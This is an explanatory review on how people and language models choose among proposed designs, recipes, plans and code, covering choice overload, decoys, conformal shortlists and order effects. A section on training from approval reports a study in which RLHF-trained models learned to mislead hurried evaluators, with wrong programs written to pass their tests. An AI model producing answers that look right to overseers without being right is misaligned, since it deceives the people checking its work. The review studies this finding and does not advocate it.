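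There is also some reason to doubt the simulator's figures. The best of the sixteen drones weighs about 11 kg and has a listed maximum lift of 241 kg, but its listed maximum thrust of 1,001 newtons would support only about 102 kg. The better of the two drones has a similar mismatch, with enough thrust for 29 kg and a listed lift of 50 kg. Unless the two measures refer to different conditions, at least one of them is wrong. The top drone's simulated performance is also probably too high because of the optimizer's curse. Participants who distrusted an odd-looking drone despite its very high figures may therefore have been right to do so.

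Xu and colleagues accept that either explanation could be right. To tell which, someone would have to build and fly both the drones that participants dropped when the pictures appeared and those they chose instead, then compare each drone's measured performance with its simulated performance. If both groups fell short of the simulation by the same amount, people learned nothing useful about performance from the pictures. If the dropped drones fell much further short, people had seen a real weakness in them.

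Even a real weakness might not justify rejecting a drone. In the set of two, the best drone's simulated hover time is about twice the other's, so a weakness would have to cut that time by about half before the drone fell behind on that measure. The test flights should also include cross-winds and measurements of repair time, since those were among the participants' concerns. The experiment would be inexpensive to start, because the two drones in the smallest set are listed at about $1,500 combined.

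### Chemists choosing molecules

Drug researchers already run a version of this test, because they make and test many of the molecules they choose. They often begin with docking, where a program estimates how well each molecule fits into a protein. The program uses simplified calculations, and some molecules score well only because of an error. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, researchers typically concentrate on the top 0.01% or 0.001% of molecules, or even fewer. This makes the optimizer's curse a particular risk. Chemists usually look at the predicted fit of the top-scoring molecules and remove those with an obvious fault, such as a strained shape.

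Some evidence suggests that looking at the candidates helps. *G protein-coupled receptors*, a review, describes a search through 138 million molecules for ones that bind to a dopamine receptor. About a quarter of the molecules tested were hits, meaning they worked in the laboratory. The ones people had selected by eye were more potent but no more likely to be hits.

Another set of test results, in *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), shows an advantage on both counts:

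| How researchers chose the molecules | Hits | Hit rate | Median Ki of the hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manually | 45 of 174 | 25.9% | 61 µM |
| Automatically | 149 of 776 | 19.2% | 173 µM |
| A mixture of the two | 104 of 560 | 18.6% | 139 µM |

Ki measures how much of a molecule it takes to block the target, so a lower value is better. The difference in hit rate between manual and automatic choices is barely statistically significant. Also, nobody assigned molecules to the groups at random, so the people choosing may have started with better molecules. Still, both sources point to more potent molecules when people choose, which supports the idea that experts can see something the scores leave out.

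This may not carry over to drones. A chemist inspecting a docked molecule looks for particular faults, and laboratory tests in the field regularly show which judgements were right. A student who has never built an off-level drone hasn't had that feedback.

Chemists also agree more about what to reject than about what to choose. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* reports that at least 75% of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the compounds they reviewed, judging 7% bad and 1% good, although the average chemist accepted 45%. Pictures may therefore be more useful for ruling out a faulty candidate than for choosing the best one. A "none of these" button would help here too. Some of the Novartis chemists complained about pairs in which both molecules had clearly problematic features, and the researchers removed such pairs.

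AI-generated molecules may also look less unusual than AI-generated drones. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) compared them with real molecules that the AI hadn't seen. Four chemists who didn't know the source of each molecule were no better than chance at identifying the AI's proposals, and they didn't favour any source when choosing. If the proposals look normal, a preference for familiar designs can't do much harm. With only four chemists, though, the study could have missed a moderate preference.

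### Showing the data first

Xu and colleagues propose showing people the performance data first and the pictures afterwards. In all three sets, the drone that most students picked from pictures alone was worse than another drone in the set on every scored measure. Anyone who first narrowed the set by appearance would probably have discarded the better drone before seeing its performance data.

But changing the order may not be enough. If participants saw the formats in the order that seems likely, they had already chosen from the data when the picture returned, and their accuracy still fell. The program could save a person's choice from the data, then show the pictures and ask for a reason if the person wants to change that choice. An engineer can test a worry that a drone will be unstable in a cross-wind, but not a feeling that it looks wrong. Nobody has tested whether asking for reasons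 would keep the useful changes and prevent the others.

Drug researchers already look at scores before pictures. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* describes a search in which researchers grouped the 100,000 top-scoring molecules by similarity. They inspected the best-scoring molecule from each group and chose 31 from the 1,000 highest-ranking groups. The scores had removed almost the whole collection before anyone looked at a picture, so a preference for familiar shapes could affect only the choice among high-scoring candidates. That preference could still lead researchers to pass over the most original ones.

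If people keep giving the same good reason for rejecting candidates, the designer can add it to the model. *Optimal compound downselection to promote diversity and parallel chemistry* (Fromer, Volkova and Coley, 2025) does this for SPARROW, a program that chooses which molecules to make. SPARROW already accounted for each molecule's usefulness and the cost and feasibility of making it. The paper adds three factors that chemists usually judge by intuition: the risk that a synthesis fails, the variety of the batch, and whether several molecules can be made in parallel. The drone simulator could likewise estimate repair time and stability in a cross-wind. Participants could then see how long an unusual layout takes to repair, instead of guessing from the picture.

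## How the number, order and mix of candidates change the choice

An engineer can't pick a recipe that the program left off the screen. With sixteen fermentation recipes instead of four, the set is more likely to contain an excellent one, but the engineer has sixteen lists of eight settings to compare and may well miss it. The chance of ending up with an excellent recipe is:

chance of success = chance that the set contains one × chance of picking one if it does

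Suppose each recipe has a 20% chance of being excellent, independently of the others. A set of n recipes then contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The picking rates below are guesses:

| Candidates | Set contains an excellent one | Engineer picks one if it does | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 90% | 32% |
| 4 | 59% | 80% | 47% |
| 8 | 83% | 65% | 54% |
| 16 | 97% | 45% | 44% |

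Eight is the best number here, but sixteen would be better if its picking rate were 60% instead of 45%. The best number depends on how quickly people get worse at picking as the set grows, and on how varied the candidates are. Eight recipes made up of four pairs of near-duplicates have only a 59% chance of including an excellent one, the same as a set of four, and they take longer to read.

The table counts every other pick as a failure, which makes large sets look worse than they are. Suppose instead that true yields vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the engineer's impressions of the recipes have a correlation of 0.7 with their true yields. If both follow a normal distribution, the average results are as follows:

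| Candidates | Best yield in the set, above average | Yield of the engineer's pick, above average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 4 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 2.6 |

As the set grows, regret rises, but so does the yield of the batch the engineer runs. A company that judged its display by regret within the set would shorten the list and get less product. A larger set lowers the yield only if it makes the engineer's judgement sufficiently less accurate. Going from four recipes to eight raises the yield as long as the correlation between the engineer's judgement and the actual yield stays above about 0.51.

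For this reason, the lower accuracy with eight and sixteen drones than with two isn't in itself an argument for short lists, and the sets also differed in other ways. Savage and del Rio Chanona's simulated choosers mostly gained from having more alternatives, but simulated choosers don't get tired, so we need experiments on people to find out whether human judgement gets worse as the list grows.

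### Choice overload

In the best-known experiment on the number of options, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 jams, and gave a discount coupon to everyone who stopped. More people stopped for the 24 jams, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who stopped for the six. In another experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates were less satisfied with their choice than people who chose from six (5.5 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale). They were also much less likely to accept a box of chocolates instead of money as payment for taking part. This kind of harm from having too many options is called choice overload.

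Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged seven options and the large sets 34. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations toward overload (95% interval −0.09 to 0.12), which is practically zero. Attempts to repeat the jam study in a German supermarket and the chocolate study in a laboratory found no overload. Published experiments reported overload more often than unpublished ones, and older experiments more often than recent ones. Both patterns suggest that the surprising early results were easier to publish.

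An average near zero can still hide large effects in opposite directions. Some of the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues list compared the same choice under two conditions. A positive number means overload, and a negative one means that people did better with more options:

| Choice | Condition | Effect of the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils | One attribute to compare | −0.12 |
| Pencils | Six attributes | 0.81 |
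| MP3 players | Four attributes | −0.28 |
| MP3 players | Nine attributes | 0.54 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 |
| Chocolates | Time pressure | 1.21 |
| Chocolates | People with an ideal chocolate in mind | −0.36 |
| Chocolates | People without one | 0.72 |

These experiments were small (the one on time pressure had only 21 people in each condition), so the exact figures mean little. But the pattern fits a later analysis by Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, which covered 99 observations and 7,202 people. They found four conditions that make overload more likely:

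- the options are complex
- the decision is difficult
- people are unsure what they want
- people mainly want to save effort

Once Chernev and colleagues took these conditions into account, the overall effect of set size was significant.

The two analyses disagree less than their main findings suggest. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that people with expertise or clear preferences benefit from more options. They found conditions that seemed necessary for overload but none sufficient to produce it, so they doubted that anyone could say when it would definitely occur. Chernev and colleagues were more confident that their four conditions predict it. On either view, a jam stall's higher sales with six jams are not enough reason for a designer to cut a list to six.

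The fermentation engineer could be overloaded, because each recipe has eight settings and the engineer may not know how much ten points of yield are worth. Overload is less likely because the engineer knows the process and can spend an hour choosing a recipe for a two-week batch. The results for pencils and MP3 players also suggest that showing fewer details about each recipe might help as much as showing fewer recipes. Sixteen recipes with a forecast yield, a cost and a warning about anything unusual may be easier to choose from than six recipes with every setting shown.

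Nearly all of this research measured how satisfied people were, whether they chose anything and how much they consumed, rather than how well they chose. A shopper can leave without buying jam, but an engineer with an empty tank will probably run something, and an engineer who is slightly dissatisfied may still have picked a better recipe. Iyengar and Lepper did measure the quality of the result in one experiment, where students wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from. But choosing a topic isn't much like judging which of several designs will perform best.

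### Decoys

Adding a candidate can also change how people choose between the ones already on the screen. Take A (80% yield, $1,000 a batch), B (70%, $600) and C (68%, $800) from the fermentation example. B dominates C, but A doesn't, because it costs more than C. Suppose 100 engineers see only A and B, and 50 choose each. Another 100 see all three, and 40 choose A, 58 choose B and 2 choose C. Hardly anyone chooses C, but adding it has made B more popular. Researchers call this shift towards B the decoy effect or the attraction effect, and C is the decoy. One explanation is that B's advantage over C in both yield and cost gives people an obvious reason to choose B, and they have no similar reason to choose A.

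This violates regularity, the assumption in most models of choice that adding an option can't make another more likely to be chosen (Das, 2026, *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*). A different decoy should push people towards A instead. If the third candidate yielded 78% at $1,100, it would be worse than A on both objectives but not worse than B on yield. Whoever chooses the third candidate can therefore influence the choice between A and B without changing the figures for either. An optimiser could do this by accident, because a method that picks candidates for their acquisition scores and variety doesn't check whether one dominates another.

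Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic tested decoys in charts in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2017). With three options, they partly reproduced the attraction effect in a table and found a similar one in a scatter plot. They still found the bias in scatter plots with many more options, too many for a practical table. When a display shows candidates around a Pareto front, a cluster of poor candidates just behind one part of the front could therefore make that part look better.

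In a follow-up study, *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations*, highlighting the better options weakened the bias, and letting people delete the dominated points from the view reduced it much more. So marking dominated candidates with crosses, as ParetoLens does, probably reduces the bias less than hiding them would.

Hiding them is less safe when the values are forecasts. If the forecast errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 5 points, C has a 39% chance of yielding more than B, and an engineer who badly needs a high yield might not want the program to hide C. The program could hide only the candidates that are very likely to be worse on every objective, and include a button to show them again.

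Decoys don't work in every task. Ibarra and Suri (2025), in *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice*, tried to replicate an experiment in which rhesus macaques had shown a decoy effect when telling visual stimuli apart, and did not find the effect reliable. Unlike that task, choosing between yield and cost has no correct answer that a person could see, so the result is only weak evidence against decoy effects in design choices.

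### The pull of the middle

People also tend to prefer an option that lies between two others, which is known as the compromise effect. Take four candidates from the Pareto front, in order of yield and cost: D (55%, $450), B (70%, $600), E (76%, $780) and A (80%, $1,000). Suppose one group of 100 engineers sees D, B and E, and another sees B, E and A:

| | D | B | E | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 20 | 50 | 30 | not shown |
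| Second group | not shown | 30 | 50 | 20 |

Both groups could choose B or E, at the same yields and costs. Each group prefers the candidate in the middle of its options, which is B for the first group and E for the second. When a program shows only three points from a long front, where it cuts off the ends determines which point becomes the compromise.

Choosing the middle candidate can be sensible for someone who doesn't know what they want. Suppose the engineer in the second group thinks a point of yield is worth between $10 and $80. B could turn out to be as much as $400 worse than the best of the three, A as much as $300 worse, and E only as much as $120 worse. Picking E therefore limits the possible loss. Not every middle candidate does this, and the engineer no longer has this reason to pick E after working out what a point of yield is worth.

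In Chen and Jiao's poster study, the share of central choices was 56% in the varied sets and 34% in the similar ones, but the 34% counts only two of the four central posters. If people chose the other two just as often, the share in the similar sets was about 68%, higher than in the varied ones.

The rate expected by chance also doubles, from 25% to 50%. The pull would still be stronger in the varied sets, at 31 percentage points above chance compared with 18. The conclusion might therefore still hold, but it would depend on a smaller difference than the published one and on a guess about the uncounted posters.

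Chen and Jiao also asked participants which poster best represented each set. People chose a central one in 66% of the varied sets, somewhat more often than when they chose the one they liked. People who liked a central poster gave much the same reasons for liking it as everyone else gave for their choices, such as that it was more attractive. Chen and Jiao take this to mean that people didn't notice they were drawn to central posters. We would also expect these answers if moderately busy posters were simply nicer.

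Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the range of posters they show. One group would see posters from the sparsest to the moderately busy, and another would see posters from the moderately busy to the busiest. Taste would explain the choice if both groups chose the same moderately busy posters, whereas the set would be shaping the choice if each group chose the middle of its own range. The same test would be easy to run with recipes by showing each group a different stretch of one Pareto front.

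### Pairs instead of a full list

Chen and Jiao suggest showing a few designs at a time, so that people don't form an impression of the whole set. The extreme version is to show two candidates, keep the winner, and compare it with the next one. Das argues that people choose better this way. In Das's example, coffee is the best drink for the consumer, followed by juice and then tea. When offered all three at once, the consumer has a 40% chance of considering only juice and tea, and so picks coffee 60% of the time. When offered a pair that includes coffee, the consumer picks coffee 90% of the time. Coffee has to win twice, so the consumer ends up with it 81% of the time.

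The argument is theoretical, and the 60% and 81% follow from attention rates that Das chose for the example. Das also works out what happens if people are equally attentive in both formats. If the consumer considers each drink shown with probability p, the chance of considering all three in the full list is p³, and the chance of considering every drink in both rounds of pairs is p⁴. At p = 0.9, that is 73% for the full list and 66% for the pairs. Pairs do better only if people are sufficiently more attentive to each drink. If p is 0.70 with three drinks on display, it has to rise above about 0.76 with two.

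Longer lists need more comparisons, and the order starts to matter a lot. Suppose the engineer compares eight recipes in a chain, always keeping the winner, and the best recipe wins each of its comparisons 90% of the time:

| Where the best recipe enters | Comparisons it has to win | Chance that the engineer ends up with it |
|---|---|---|
| In the first pair | 7 | 48% |
| Fifth | 4 | 66% |
| Last | 1 | 90% |

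If the recipes come in random order, the best one has a 65% chance of winning on average. A knockout tournament also takes seven comparisons, but the best recipe has to win only three of them, so it has a 73% chance wherever it starts. A designer using pairs should therefore probably use a knockout.

Showing candidates in pairs also has a drawback that this arithmetic leaves out. Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that seeing many options together makes them easier to compare directly and gives people a sense of the range of quality. An engineer who sees recipes two at a time may keep one at 70% without knowing that all the others are above 75%. This problem is smaller if each pair is shown with a small chart of the whole set.

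### Order effects

A candidate's position may affect the choice even in a simple list, but earlier research on people is inconsistent. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites some experiments with two options that found an advantage of around 30% for the first, and others that found people favoured the last. In the paper's own experiment, 30 people each made 50 choices between two products from an online shop. The product they viewed first had an advantage of 4 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

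The order of candidates seems to have a modest, hard-to-predict effect on people's choices. A program can easily deal with this by putting the candidates in a new random order for each person and each round, so that no type of candidate always benefits. Many programs instead list the candidate with the highest acquisition score first. If people then choose it more often, nobody can tell whether they agreed with the score or just started at the top. Shuffling the list and printing the score beside each candidate would give people the same information without always putting the highest-scoring candidate first.

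### Shortlists that vary in length

The number of candidates doesn't have to be the same every time. When one candidate is clearly ahead, a list of one or two is enough, and when the model can't separate six of them, it is more honest to show all six. Conformal prediction is a method for building such lists so that they contain the right answer at a rate the designer chooses. It was developed for problems with a right answer, such as identifying the object in a photograph. The common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

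1. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. For lists that contain the right answer at least 80% of the time, α is 0.2.
2. Collect n past cases that the model hasn't trained on and for which the right answer is known.
3. For each case, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position k, where k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Call this score q.
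5. For a new case, list every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose nine past cases have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. With α at 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.80. The list for a new case then includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.20:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | List |
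|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Answer 1 |
| Hard case | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.10 | Answers 1, 2 and 3 |

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because q comes from the model's record on past cases. A worse model produces longer lists. But the new cases have to be like the past ones, and the 80% is an average over all cases, so the lists could contain the right answer 95% of the time in easy cases and 60% in hard ones, where people most need them.

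A shorter list helps only if people gain more from having fewer options than they lose when the right answer is missing. Suppose a person picks the right answer 70% of the time from a full list of sixteen. If a shortlist contains the right answer 90% of the time, and the person picks it in 85% of those cases, they choose correctly about 77% of the time overall (0.90 × 0.85). If a stricter shortlist contains it 75% of the time, and the person picks it in 92% of those cases, they choose correctly 69% of the time, which is worse than with the full list.

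In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) report a preregistered randomised trial in which participants saw either conformal lists, which vary in length, or fixed-length lists with the same guaranteed rate of containing the right answer. People with the conformal lists were more accurate. Since both kinds of list were equally reliable, the benefit probably came from the varying length, because a long list signals a hard case and a short one saves reading when the case is easy.

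In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) studied 2,751 participants and found that people who had to choose from the list did better than people who could also choose something else. Apparently, people who chose an answer outside the list were wrong more often than they found a correct answer it had missed. This is a reason to doubt the value of a "none of these" button, but the participants were not experts with private knowledge of a process, and a wrong label doesn't have consequences such as occupying a tank for two weeks.

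The benefit also depends on what the list is compared with. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared conformal lists with a single top prediction and with a fixed number of top predictions. For easy images, the conformal lists were no better and sometimes worse. They had some advantage for images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the lists were short.

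*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the more basic problem that the best way to use such a list is not well defined. A list of three answers doesn't show which is most likely. Someone could treat all three as equally likely, pick the one that looked best before they saw the list, or use the length only as a warning. The program could print the model's probabilities beside the answers, but that would remove part of the appeal of a simple list. The paper also raises the question of how to design these lists for experts who know things the model doesn't. That knowledge helps most when the model is wrong, but in those cases the right answer is often missing from the list.

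The fermentation engineer would have trouble using the method. To calculate the scores, the laboratory needs past cases in which it knows which candidate was best, but it usually runs one recipe from each set and never learns how the other three would have done. An optimiser also keeps moving into new regions, so its next candidates aren't like its past ones. The method suits candidates that a laboratory can test in bulk or simulate accurately enough.

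### Letting a language model make the shortlist

A program can cut thousands of numerical candidates to a handful by sorting them, and their order in the file makes no difference. Research proposals and written plans have no numerical value to sort by. A language model can read hundreds of them in minutes and narrow them down, but language models have their own versions of overload and order effects.

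Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models increasingly long lists of options with one right answer. On a medical diagnosis task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49% with 640. Three smaller open models fell below 10% with 640. Every model in the study got worse as the list grew, though newer models may well do better. Asking a model to reason step by step raised its accuracy but didn't stop the decline.

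Padding the input with irrelevant sentences did much less harm than adding options, so the amount of text doesn't seem to be the main cause. An option's position in the list mattered more. With 160 options in the diagnosis task, 81% of the answers from the open model Llama-3.1-8B and 46% of those from the larger Qwen3-30B came from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. Either model would have been unlikely to pick a good proposal near the bottom of a long file.

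Two simple changes to the procedure each raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by about 20 percentage points with 160 options. In one, the model chooses the best option from each small group, and the winners go on to the next round. In the other, the model sees the options in several different orders, and the program combines its answers. With groups of five, the first method takes four rounds to narrow 160 options to one. If GPT-5.4 kept its 98.5% accuracy in every round, it would choose the right answer in all four 94% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the single long list. The real gain would be smaller, because the wrong answers that reach the later rounds are the most convincing.

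These tests are also harder than shortlisting, because Lin and colleagues required the model to name the one right answer, while a shortlist of eight only has to include it. A model that picks the best proposal half the time might still put it in the top eight nearly every time. Keeping more than one winner from each group would make that more likely, but would take a few more rounds.

Order affects choices even in short lists. Cherep and colleagues had 17 models choose between two products while shopping online. When the products had the same customer rating, viewing order significantly affected the choices of 13 models. Twelve favoured the second product they viewed, while GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first. For GPT-5 and o3, the effect was close to zero. In Lin and colleagues' long lists, early options had the advantage, so a designer can't correct for order with a fixed rule and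 has to shuffle the options.

Order had the most influence when the products were otherwise similar. Candidates competing for the last place on a shortlist are likely to be similar in quality too. Sales phrases also influenced most models more when ratings and prices were equal. In that case, adding a phrase such as "This product is a best seller!" moved the choices of most models by 10 to 60 percentage points. A proposal that describes itself as groundbreaking might gain a place on a shortlist in the same way.

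When a choice involves a trade-off, a model may also give too much weight to the one objective the user mentions. In the shopping experiment, when the instructions mentioned that the user had a tight budget, the models chose almost entirely on price and gave ratings little weight. A person who gives that instruction usually still wants a decent product. If an engineer tells a model that cost matters, it may shortlist only the cheapest recipes and leave out a slightly more expensive one with a much higher yield. It would be safer to ask the model to remove candidates with definite faults and keep a range of trade-offs between the objectives.

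A team can check what its shortlister throws away by sometimes replacing one candidate in the set with a random reject, unlabelled and in a random position. If the shortlister were no better than chance, people choosing from sets of four would pick the reject about a quarter of the time, or 12 or 13 times in 50 choices. If they pick it only twice, the shortlister is removing candidates that people don't want. Collecting 50 choices takes a week or two when someone chooses many times a day. A laboratory that runs one batch a fortnight would need almost two years, so it would do better to have an engineer read through a sample of the rejects.

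## Choosing among drafts, code and plans written by language models

Suppose the fermentation engineer asks a language model for four written plans, instead of asking an optimiser for four lists of eight numerical settings. Each plan is two pages long and covers the recipe, the order of the steps, the measurements to take and the reasons it should work. The plans take much longer to compare than the lists, and a serious fault may be hidden in one line. If a plan predicts a yield of 80%, the engineer usually has no standard deviation for that figure and no record of how often such predictions are right.

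The way developers train language models can make this worse. A surrogate model's forecasts come from measured yields, whereas developers often train language models partly on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. But raters can only reward what they notice, so the training can make answers look better without making them more correct.

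### Training on approval

In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers:

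| Task and training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot ratings | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

People approved of the models' answers more often after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are wrong, and a person accepts 90% of the right ones. At the programming rates above, the person would accept 54 programs before training, of which 18 would be wrong, and 65 after training, of which 29 would be wrong.

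In the programming task, the researchers imitated how people check code by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. One did so but passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions.

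The models were small and the time limits were strict. Evaluators couldn't carefully read a passage of several thousand words in three minutes, so they had to depend on the model's argument. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current models, or about an engineer who has several hours to check the work. But the same thing could happen with any model if its training rewards whatever a hurried reader accepts.

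One remedy is to reward correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy improved, and wrong answers misled people far less often. This approach requires a reliable way to score thousands of answers, which exists for short programs but not for two-page fermentation plans. Developers could also reward answers that are easy to check, such as programs made of short, separate functions, or claims with an exact quotation from the source. A third approach is to give evaluators help from another model, which might write tests, criticise the answer or argue the other side. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had mostly not tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a deliberately sabotaged model, but in their study it was little better than guessing.

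### Several answers to one question

Someone who can't check an answer can ask for another and see whether the two agree. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages from an AI assistant about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. Participants, who couldn't look anything up, first gave their own answer, then read the passages and answered three questions about the topic.

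People who saw conflicting passages rated the assistant as less capable. They were also less likely to adopt its answer. These are the shares of people who switched to the answer in the passages, or in the majority of them, after starting with a different one:

| | All passages agree | Two passages against one |
|---|---|---|
| The passages or the majority are right | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
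| The passages or the majority are wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people more cautious by about the same amount towards right and wrong answers, which is unsurprising because the passages gave them little help in telling which answer was right. When all the passages were wrong, nearly everyone who had started with the right answer gave it up.

Lee and colleagues also report that conflicting passages improved comprehension for people who read two passages, but not for those who read three. The evidence for this is weaker, because average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed, and the improvement appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were right. Passages conflict exactly when some are right and others are wrong, so it is hard to separate the effect of conflict from the effect of that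 share.

The researchers also reweighted their data to simulate assistants of different accuracy. At every accuracy level from 50% to 98%, reading two passages gave better scores than reading one, and the advantage grew as accuracy rose. If errors were independent, two passages from an assistant that is right 98% of the time would agree in about 96% of cases, so disagreement can't explain much of the advantage at that accuracy. People may have learned more from reading the same facts twice in different words.

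Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied advice from several AIs over a longer series of choices. Their two experiments had 348 participants, who each made 50 predictions about people's incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date. Each time, they made a first prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

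People predicted income more accurately with three advisers than with one (74% correct compared with 71%), and did the same for dating (medians of 68% and 64%), but three advisers made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. This doesn't establish that five are worse than three, because each group had only about 30 people and the dating result for five came close to significance.

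Agreement among the advisers had a larger effect. With three advisers, participants who had started with a different answer from the majority responded as follows:

| | Unanimous | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Income: switches to right advice | 90% | 46% |
| Income: keeps a right answer against wrong advice | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending: switches to right advice | 54% | 31% |
| Reoffending: keeps a right answer against wrong advice | 42% | 75% |
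| Dating: switches to right advice | 59% | 37% |
| Dating: keeps a right answer against wrong advice | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting adviser protected people from bad advice, but also led them to ignore good advice. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because these panels were right more often than the participants were. Some people described social pressure, including one who felt they "had to go along" when the advisers formed a majority. With five advisers, a split of four to one still helped people improve on their first answers, but a split of three to two didn't. Giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational style made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed them.

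If the advisers' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But they had learned from the same data, so their errors probably overlapped. Four plans from one language model can also share mistakes, like the two verdicts on each used car in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. Errors in plans from different models might be more independent, but those models may have learned from many of the same documents.

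### Drafts as starting points

The engineer may also use the drafts as a starting point for a fifth plan. The way a screen arranges examples can then affect what people try next. In *Formulating or Fixating* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2024), 182 people searched a grid of 10,000 squares for the highest score, 100. Clicking a square revealed its score, and each person had 60 clicks. Before a round, they received ten example squares with their scores. One group saw the examples in place on the grid, another saw them in a list, and a third saw one at a time and could open a menu to see the rest.

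The average best score was 92.7 with the map, 90.4 with the list and 93.4 with the menu. Scores with the list were significantly lower than with the other two. All three groups had averaged about 91 in an earlier practice round without examples, so the list group did not improve even with ten examples and some practice.

About 31% of the map group said they used the examples to work out the shape of the whole space, compared with 11% of the list group. The list group more often started from a high-scoring example and searched around it. In both rounds, 16% of the list group and 5% of the map group made only small moves for the first 30 clicks, which is a poor strategy on a grid with many false peaks.

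However, the menu did as well as the map, and 61% of the people who had the menu never opened it. The experiment therefore gives a stronger reason to avoid lists than to build maps, and showing a single example may work as well as a map. Varied examples also helped slightly, raising the average best score from 91.5 to 92.7.

Readers find it hard to see where written plans differ. A screen can show them, even though the plans have no natural positions on a map. In *HiLDe* (2025), programmers struggled to spot meaningful differences among a few complete programs, and were frustrated when many of the programs were similar. They explored the options better with a tool that showed alternatives at individual points in the code. For the engineer, a screen could show what the drafts have in common once and mark where they differ, such as whether the feed stays slow throughout or speeds up after the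 third day.

### Checking code by running it

Code has an advantage over most writing, because the person choosing can run it. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a tool called TiCoder that uses this to narrow down a set of programs:

1. A language model writes several programs for the same request, along with some tests.
2. The tool runs every test on every program.
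3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly, and asks the programmer whether that result is what they want.
4. It removes the programs that contradict the answer, then asks about another test.

The tool scores each test by counting the programs that pass and the programs that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. A test that two of five programs pass scores 0.67, and a test that only one passes scores 0.25. The first test is more useful because either answer removes at least two programs.

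Fifteen programmers tried three versions of the tool, each on a different task. Every task had five programs, only one of which was correct. The basic version showed all five programs immediately. In the other two, the programmers first either said whether each of two tests should pass or filled in each test's expected result.

| | Programs only | Judge the tests | Fill in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
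| Tasks judged correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Judging the tests significantly improved accuracy. Filling in results produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance, as could the differences in time. Answering the tests correctly left three or four programs to choose from, so a random guess would have been right at most a third of the time. The shorter list alone therefore can't explain a score of 84%. The tests may have helped mainly by making people think about unusual inputs.

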